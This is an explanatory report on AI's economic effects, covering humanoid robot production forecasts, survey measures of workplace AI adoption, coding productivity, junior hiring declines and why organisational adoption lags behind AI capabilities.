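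A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, perhaps after many attempts, with familiar objects and an operator out of view. In paid work, it must keep up a useful speed for a whole shift and recover from its own mistakes. The American company Figure has published unusually detailed results from a real job at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where its robots moved sheet-metal parts from a rack to a welding fixture. Figure reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time in 2025, or about one every 50 seconds. This was real production work, but it was a single repetitive task, and the hours equal about eight months of one full-time job.

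### How many humanoids could there be by 2036?

Doubling IDC's half-year count gives about 50,000 humanoids for 2026. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts the same number for China alone, up from its earlier forecast of 28,000. Doubling the highest Chinese count gives 80,000. If companies make S robots in 2026 and output doubles every d years, they make S × 2^(n/d) robots n years later. If output doubled annually from 50,000, companies would make 50,000 × 2¹⁰, or about 51 million, robots in 2036 and about 102 million in total from 2026 through 2036.

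| Output doubles every | Built in 2036, starting from 50,000 | Built in all, 2026–2036 | Built in all, starting from 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51 million | 102 million | 164 million |
| 18 months | 5.1 million | 14 million | 22 million |
| 2 years | 1.6 million | 5.3 million | 8.5 million |
| 3 years | 500,000 | 2.3 million | 3.6 million |
| 8 years (the pace of industrial robots) | 120,000 | 900,000 | 1.4 million |

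The future number of humanoid robots depends far more on the growth rate than on the disputed number that exist today. If the number doubles every year, starting from 80,000 instead of 50,000 means reaching any given total about eight months sooner. Slowing the doubling time from one year to two cuts the total by 95%.

The world has over 3 billion workers, so 102 million humanoids would equal about 3% of them. But robots could work longer hours. If each worked 7,000 hours a year at human speed, together they would do as much as 350 million people working 2,000 hours each, or about 12% of the workforce. At half speed, they would match about 6%. Wear makes little difference here because, with annual doubling, about 94% of the robots would be less than four years old.

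If annual output of humanoid robots kept doubling every year, companies would have built 1.5 billion of them, one for every two workers today, by about 2040. To reach that total within ten years, by 2036, output would have to double every eight and a half months. IDC's figures imply that it recently doubled every five months, but at that pace companies would build more than 800 billion robots in 2036 alone, or about 100 for every person alive. Growth will therefore slow at some point, and the forecast depends mostly on when that happens.

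### Could robots build robots?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues that physical output could grow very fast if AI can already do essentially all cognitive work. At first, people would do skilled physical jobs with little training by following AI's instructions, perhaps through a headset, while AI designed better products and ran factories more efficiently. Forethought argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots and factories, so that the whole system could copy itself about once a year even with current physical technology. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in weeks or days.

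The early part of the argument avoids Moravec's paradox because people supply the dexterity. It also fits neither prediction about AI's future very well. AI would no longer be a tool, since it would choose and direct the tasks, but people would still do most of the physical work.

The later part depends on how much work it takes to make another robot. Let R be the robot-years of labour needed to build one, including its share of the factories, mines and power supply. Let s be the share of robots that do this work, and w the share that wear out each year. The number of robots then grows at a rate of s/R − w, and doubles in

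0.69 / (s/R − w) years.

Suppose a robot lasts five years, so w is 0.2, and every robot works on making more robots. For their number to double each year, building a new robot could take at most about 1.1 robot-years of labour, including the labour in its supply chain. If half the robots did other jobs, such as nursing or construction, the limit would fall to about seven robot-months. Increasing the number of robots very fast therefore conflicts for some years with using them for other work.

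Brooks expects plenty of robots in 15 years, but he thinks that many of those called humanoids will have wheels and unfamiliar hands, and that today's approach won't give them human dexterity. Forethought can reply that a vast supply of AI researchers would invent better hands and sensors. The disagreement is about how much of robotics can be worked out by thinking. Simulation and theory can speed up the design of a gearbox, but companies still have to run it for months to find out whether it lasts. Running a thousand such tests at once helps, but they can't shorten any single test much.

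Factories can also avoid the need for dexterity by changing the product or the layout, as car plants did for welding robots. This makes robots that build robots more plausible than robots that do most physical work, because some of that work, such as caring for frail patients, can't be redesigned to suit a robot.

Raw materials and electricity look like smaller obstacles, except for the rare-earth magnets in the robots' motors. If each humanoid weighed 60 kilograms, 51 million would need about 3 million tonnes of material, around 2% of what goes into the world's new cars each year. With 2-kilowatt-hour batteries, they would take less than a tenth of current battery output. Running 102 million of them at 500 watts for 7,000 hours a year would use about 1% of the world's electricity. But at around 3 kilograms of magnets each, 51 million humanoids would need some 150,000 tonnes, perhaps half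 of what the world now makes in a year.

Factories take time to build, even when demand is high. American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling every 15 months, but this was in a war economy and lasted only five years. In peacetime, worldwide sales of electric cars rose from about 130,000 in 2012 to more than 10 million in 2022, doubling roughly every 19 months. If sales of humanoid robots grew at that pace, they would reach about 4 million a year in 2036 and total 11 million by then, or fewer than one robot for every 250 workers.

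Most humanoids can't yet do what buyers need, whereas electric cars already could. Laboratories, showrooms and trial lines will not buy millions of humanoids. Employers might if a humanoid could do a full day's work unsupervised, and sales could then grow much faster than those of electric cars did. The speed of growth therefore depends largely on progress in hands, touch and reliability, and sales figures from 2026 are weak evidence about any of these.

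## How much is AI used at work, and what has it changed so far?

Most large employers already use AI software, but humanoid robots are still rare. About half of American workers use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and average use is around two hours a week, according to surveys. Programmers now produce much more code with it, but the amount of finished software has increased far less. Any effect on national productivity is still small. Employers have hired fewer young people in occupations where AI can help with much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

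### How many firms and workers use AI?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The most common use, at 41% of firms, was generating text with a language model. But the survey also counted robots, self-driving vehicles and machine learning for data processing as AI, so a firm could qualify as an AI user without using anything like ChatGPT.

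The share of firms using AI is rising quickly. In the UK, where executives had answered the same questions in early 2025, it rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. A second international round in the summer of 2026 reached nearly 9,000 executives and found that 78% of firms used AI. That round added Canada, Mexico and South Africa, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the first round's.

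Other surveys produce very different estimates, even for the same country and the same few months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of businesses used AI, though JBizNews (2026) reports that the figure rises to about 32% when larger employers count for more.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
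|---|---|---|
| Businesses of all sizes (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same businesses | Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| The same executives | Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

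Figures this far apart can all be correct. In a hypothetical town, nine bakeries employ 10 people each and an insurance company employs 910. Only the insurer uses AI, and 200 of its staff have tried it. The town's rate of AI use is 10% of firms, 20% of workers, or 91% of workers if we count everyone whose employer uses it. The US is somewhat like this town. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56%.

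Allen thinks the results probably disagree mainly because of such differences in whom the surveys sample and how they count them. The Census Bureau's own figures suggest that these differences explain only part of the disagreement. Weighting by employment raises the bureau's estimate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of its 60-point gap with the executives' 78%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions and in who answers them.

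Reported AI use depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the reported rate among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times its previous level. A factory that uses ChatGPT only to write job adverts could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The executives' survey instead showed respondents a list of technologies, which probably reminded some of them of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

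Survey respondents also differ in what they know. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Senior executives should be better informed, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report using AI. Workers know how they use it themselves, including uses they haven't told their managers about.

Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on how often someone must use it to count as a user. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees, in which 50% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% every day.

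Yotzov and colleagues describe the 78% figure for the US as a share of firms, but Allen, who uses the same American survey, describes it as weighted by employment. If Allen is right, the 69% figure may also overstate how many firms use AI. Either way, the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The number of workers who use it, and for how long, is a better measure.

### Widespread but shallow

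The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than a quarter didn't use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. A separate survey of about 3,000 US employees found an average of 1.8 hours, or less than 5% of a 40-hour week. By summer 2026, the executives' average had risen to 2.1 hours.

People use AI for only a small part of their working week, which limits how much it could have raised output so far. If people work 25% faster during the 1.8 hours a week they use AI, they finish work that would otherwise have taken 2.25 hours. That saves 27 minutes a week, or about 1% of their working time. If AI doubled their speed during those 1.8 hours, it would save 4.5%.

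For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their exact occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. Use was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or dealing with people directly. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it.

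AI use at work can be shallow because workers use it for only a few hours, or because some people in a job use it and others don't. The second pattern helps identify the cause, because if one accountant uses AI to reconcile accounts and the accountant at the next desk doesn't, the difference can't come from what AI is able to do.

Spending is even more uneven than use. US firms expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI in 2026, but in the summer survey 2% of firms accounted for more than half of the spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds that adoption is growing rapidly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026.

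Hours of use are becoming a worse measure as people move from chatbots to agents, because an agent can work while its user does something else. Anthropic is probably the extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. A company that builds agents is a very unusual employer, but the same could happen elsewhere. A firm whose staff spent two hours a week instructing agents would look like a light user in these surveys, even if the agents did most of its work.

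### Do people delegate work to AI or do it together?

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best-known attempt to separate automation from augmentation in real use. It samples conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and uses software to sort them without staff reading them. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, such as "translate this document", with little or no further input, or only asks for adjustments to the result. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or uses it to learn.

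On Claude.ai, the website for the general public, use is split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. Augmentation made up just over half of use in Anthropic's January 2026 report, and slightly more in the February data it published in March. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but businesses may not have become more hands-on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a growing part of the traffic, and it breaks a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately.

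The June 2026 report rates conversations by how many decisions users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code conversations scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat products and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more decisions to Claude on the same kind of task. For example, the typical conversation for writing a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. Users of Claude Code also tend to choose more capable models, but a gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations with the same model. The split between automation and augmentation therefore depends partly on the product, and it could change substantially if office workers move from chatbots to agents.

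The index can classify a use of Claude as automation even if nobody has lost work. Its data don't distinguish a translator who asks Claude for a first draft and then spends an hour correcting it from a publisher who has stopped hiring translators. Claude may still be a tool in both cases. The index also counts conversations rather than hours or value, so a two-line email counts as much as a working app. On Claude.ai, 42% of conversations in February were personal.

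Claude's users are far from typical workers. Computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of use, while only 4% of US employees work in those fields. In 49% of occupations, at least a quarter of tasks have been "performed using Claude", but a task counts once it appears often enough in the conversations, even if nearly everyone in the occupation still does it without AI.

Bick and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using chat logs to study work. The software that sorts the conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it may classify a lawyer revising a contract as someone who edits documents. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and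 no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Anthropic's index is probably more reliable on how people work with Claude than on whose jobs Claude affects.

### More code, but how much more software?

AI use at work is most advanced in programming, so programming is the best place to see how a gain on one task affects the finished product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Average output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), rose from 21.2 per developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Among the 246 developers active in both periods, the average rose from 22.9 to 49.3, so the increase did not come from replacing slow programmers with fast ones. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise.

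Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so tool spending per developer must have risen at least 17-fold. These spending figures exclude one of the main tools and all the time people spent reviewing the code.

AI seems to be responsible for much of the increase. Each developer's output rose as they used AI more, and the order itself explained little once He and colleagues accounted for this. But the company was judging people by their number of pull requests, which a programmer can raise by splitting one change into two. The study also covers a single firm, with no similar firm without the order for comparison. It shows that developers can submit twice as many changes, but it is much less clear that the company got twice as much useful software.

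A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on coding, software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% and 30% increases occurred together, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

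Some of that extra activity may be valuable. Each release could contain more features or fewer bugs, and software that companies write for their own use may not be counted as releases. Recent projects may also not have reached users yet. The download figures are harder to reconcile with this view, though downloads depend on demand for new apps as well as on their quality. Most likely, AI has sped up one stage of the work, and people still spend time deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading others to use it.

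Executives report even smaller effects across whole firms. In the four-country survey, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed the number of people they employed. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. This figure is rough because executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5%. Many of the firms had used AI for only part of those three years.

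Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that US executives perceived larger gains from AI than they could measure, and that the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Managers interviewed by Peck in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (2026) likewise said that staff felt more productive but company results had hardly changed.

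### National productivity and the data-centre boom

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is faster than the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but at the low end of growth rates over the past two years. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect still appears small.

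In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) looked for AI's effect on productivity in the industries where it should appear first. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in industries such as construction, where AI can help with less of the work. But both groups have stayed close to their earlier trends, so the gap between them is not evidence of an effect from AI.

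National statistics could easily miss an effect as small as the one executives report. A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1% a year, and statisticians often revise their estimates of productivity growth by more than that. Executives in the summer 2026 survey put the gain at about 0.2% a year, which would still be hard to detect. Output is also harder to measure in services, because statisticians often estimate it from revenue. If AI lets a law firm draft the same number of contracts at half the price, the firm's measured output may fall unless the price statistics reflect the lower price.

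AI has raised GDP more visibly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because most of the money goes on imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company buys servers for $100 million and $80 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $80 million, so GDP rises by $20 million. Soto and colleagues also find that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

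None of this is evidence that AI is doing people's work. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The boom has also raised some prices, and Carollo and colleagues find that more expensive memory chips and software have pushed up overall inflation.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is starting to cause explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. That share has been rising for a long time, so its latest rise may have little to do with AI.

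### Have employers cut jobs?

So far, AI seems to have affected hiring more than firing. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 of the company's customers, and interviewees described few layoffs but less recruitment. Their experience may not be typical, since all of them work at companies that use Claude. If employers do respond this way, young people should feel it first, because they are looking for their first jobs.

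Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with payroll records for millions of US workers from ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six workers in the country. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss. The gap seems to have opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site.

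The 19% does not mean that almost a fifth of these jobs have disappeared. The Stanford lab follows a similar sample of 25,000 firms and reports these growth rates since November 2022:

| Employment growth per year | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

By April 2026, employment of young workers had fallen by about 12% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 7% in the least exposed. Growth in the least exposed jobs, such as home health aide, therefore accounts for more than a third of the gap.

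A gap of this size would hardly show up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations made up 38% of jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed occupations held about 3% of all jobs, so a 19% gap for them would equal about half a percent of all jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale has found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, which is compatible with a real effect on young workers.

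#### What else could explain the gap?

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had recruited heavily during the pandemic soon cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after adjusting for interest rates and after leaving out the technology industry. The gap also kept widening into 2026 even though interest rates started to fall in 2024, which counts against higher rates as the explanation.

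Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls, and the jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones language models can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains after they adjust for remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, whose work the Stanford lab summarises, find that exposure to remote work can explain the decline.

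AI should have the largest effect at the firms that use it, but studies comparing firms have produced conflicting results. In the US, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the US, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Neither result is decisive, because American firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted AI sooner, and Danish workers may use it whether or not their employer encourages them.

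The exposure scores are also a weak measure of actual use. Bick and colleagues found that such scores explain 5% to 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, depending on the score, and that clerical workers use AI less than their high scores predict. The Stanford lab did find that young people's employment was weakest in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation, and found no clear relationship between their employment and augmentation. This would be expected if AI were the cause, but the finding relies on chat logs, and Bick and colleagues criticise how those logs are sorted by occupation. The lab's sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it would miss young people who joined new companies.

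AI probably explains part of the American gap, given the gap's age pattern and continued growth, but it is still unclear how much.

#### France and Canada

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that in France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. European interest rates also began to rise in 2022, and office employers may have reacted more cautiously than others. Hiring can also fall because fewer people leave their jobs, so young people could find fewer openings even if AI had not replaced anyone.

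Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers have also hired fewer young people, but the decline extends to jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a weak labour market, although it could hide a smaller effect of AI. In the United States, by contrast, young people's employment has kept growing in the least exposed occupations, so a general shortage of work for the young can't explain why it has fallen in the most exposed ones.

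## Why does use lag behind what AI can do?

AI can finish programming tasks that take people a week, yet people at work use it for only about two hours a week on average. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this gap to how slowly people and organisations adapt. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg argue instead that AI agents still can't work well in groups, which firms need them to do.

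Slow organisational change seems to explain why people make so little use of AI tools that already work, while the abilities AI still lacks seem to explain more of why firms don't hand over whole jobs. The difference matters for 2036 because organisations tend to change gradually, but a single product release could add a missing ability.

### From the laboratory to the office

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new technology passes through several stages and each can happen only so fast.

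Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption comes next, followed by diffusion, which includes the changes to organisations, laws and habits that make a product pay. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research software. Narayanan, in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists the main obstacles along the way. Together they look roughly like this:

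| Stage | Example from law | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a better language model | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Another company builds a legal research tool on it | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Adoption | Some lawyers start using the tool | People need time to learn it, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Most firms use it and change how they staff and price cases | Organisations, laws and professional norms change slowly |

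The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers often learn what to fix only when people use the product. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars took about 20 years because engineers had to try each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

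How soon AI becomes useful for a task depends on how much harm a mistake can do, as well as on how much practice it can get. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses why AI that writes research reports became useful sooner than AI that shops. A wrong sentence in a draft does little harm if somebody reads the draft, but an agent with a credit card can buy the wrong thing.

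Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view. Only data about use can test it, and they warn against counting everyone who has access to a product as a user. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

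Use of those models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before that, users had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI removed this obstacle in one release, so some barriers that slow adoption are evidently much easier to remove than others.

### Safety, know-how and liability

The essay's main example of a safety limit is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for patient records, found the tool accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. But 170 hospitals and care providers had installed it since 2017, and it did not need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The case supports testing medical AI before using it,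 but it is rather weak evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt it.

Proper testing takes time. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a developer can update a sepsis algorithm every week, so the product may have changed by the end of a conventional trial. Testing can also take longer than the work that AI speeds up. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to three months, the total would fall by only a quarter, from eleven years to eight and a quarter.

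AI use is also limited because much of what office workers know isn't written down. A bookkeeper may know that one supplier always invoices twice in December and that another responds only to phone calls. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, argue that AI can't learn such things passively and has to pick them up by working in the organisation. AI can't access other information because of trade secrets and privacy rules.

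New employees also start with this handicap, but most overcome it within months. Sol Messing of Google DeepMind says the leading models can't keep learning on the job because their weights, which store what they have learned, stay fixed after training. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the remark in *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). If Messing is right, the handicap exists partly because the models lack an ability, and a model that learned as it worked would overcome much of it.

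Liability for mistakes can also delay the use of a technology for years and then quite suddenly stop mattering. Suppose a firm saves $200 by having AI review a contract without a lawyer, but AI misses an important clause in one of every 1,000 contracts, compared with one in 2,000 for the lawyer. If each missed clause costs $500,000, AI's extra mistakes cost an average of $250 per contract, so the firm is better off keeping the lawyer. If AI's error rate fell by just over 10%, the firm would be better off without one.

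Laws and professional rules don't automatically change as software becomes more accurate. A rule that requires a licensed person to sign a document still applies when the software makes fewer mistakes than the person. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that keep doctors from delegating their decisions to a chatbot. Institutions can also fail to replace old technology even when keeping it is clearly expensive. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-20th century.

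Even a firm that is free to use AI may gain little until it reorganises. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* describes earlier diagnostic software that faded from use, partly because updating it often took a lot of typing and nobody had much incentive to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up a step that wasn't the bottleneck, since earlier technologies have already provided the easy gains. Competition can cancel out the gains that remain. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as fast, they may send each other twice as many documents.

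By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how much of this could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. Clinical trials, for example, are a bottleneck, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten them. They also criticise resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

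On this view, the delay is partly a choice. If governments took the advice, AI would spread faster than the 2025 essay predicts, so its forecast of "decades" is best read as what would happen if institutions reform at their usual speed.

### How factories went electric

Narayanan illustrates the last stage with factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly two more decades to reach half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, 40 years after the first power stations opened.

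In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little about the work. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran well, so much of the change had to wait until new ones were built. David estimates that the spread of motors on individual machines accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

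Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). That was about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is like a mill with one big motor. An insurer that lets AI agents settle simple claims from start to finish, and has people handle only the disputes, might be like a mill with a motor for each machine. The insurer would need new rules about who can approve a payment, new records and different staff.

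### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a firm takes staff time before it raises output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the resulting pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a week and produce 100 units. For two years, they spend 10 of those hours reorganising the work around AI, so they produce only 90 units. Official statistics count all 100 hours but don't count the new procedures and training as output, so the firm appears to have become 10% less productive. After the redesign, the staff produce 120 units in the same 100 hours. The firm lost 10 units a week for two years and now gains 20 a week, so it needs another year to make up the loss.

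Firms don't all start at once. If a fifth of them begin such a redesign each year, average output per 100 hours falls before it rises:

| Year | Not started | Redesigning | Finished | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 98 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 96 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 104 |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 108 |
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 114 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 120 |

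In year 3, productivity is the same as at the start, even though a fifth of firms are producing 20% more than before. Effects like this can be large in practice. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software. When they included it, US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was about 16% higher at the end of 2017 than in the official figures.

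The J-curve is easy to misuse, because a firm that wastes 10 hours a week on a useless technology also produces 90 units. Flat productivity is evidence of a J-curve only if firms are spending time on redesign and those that have finished are more productive than the rest. The survey evidence on AI doesn't clearly fit a J-curve, since executives reported a very small average gain in productivity and no dip. Most firms have probably not yet begun the time-consuming work of redesign.

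### What AI agents may still lack

Imas and colleagues also ask why the economy looks much the same when AI's abilities have grown quickly. They point out that tests usually compare one AI with one person, whereas customers buy from organisations. Their model separates competence, or skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Competence determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size, while coordination determines how far the firm can grow before extra workers get in each other's way.

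In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Firms need both skills, so the model takes the harmonic mean of the workers' average scores for the two skills, which one low score pulls down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI could therefore match the average person on tests and still be less competent than a team of specialists. Running a thousand copies wouldn't make up for its weaknesses, because every copy has the same ones.

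Output per worker peaks when the number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is their average coordination and 1.75 is a constant that Imas and colleagues chose for the example. With c at 0.75, the best size is six workers. At 0.9 it is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c reaches 1, the limit disappears and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents are well below that threshold. In tests from 2025, teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or failed to check results. Adding agents reduced performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, but its researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

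新智元 reports that an AI team's output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would therefore produce only three to five times as much.

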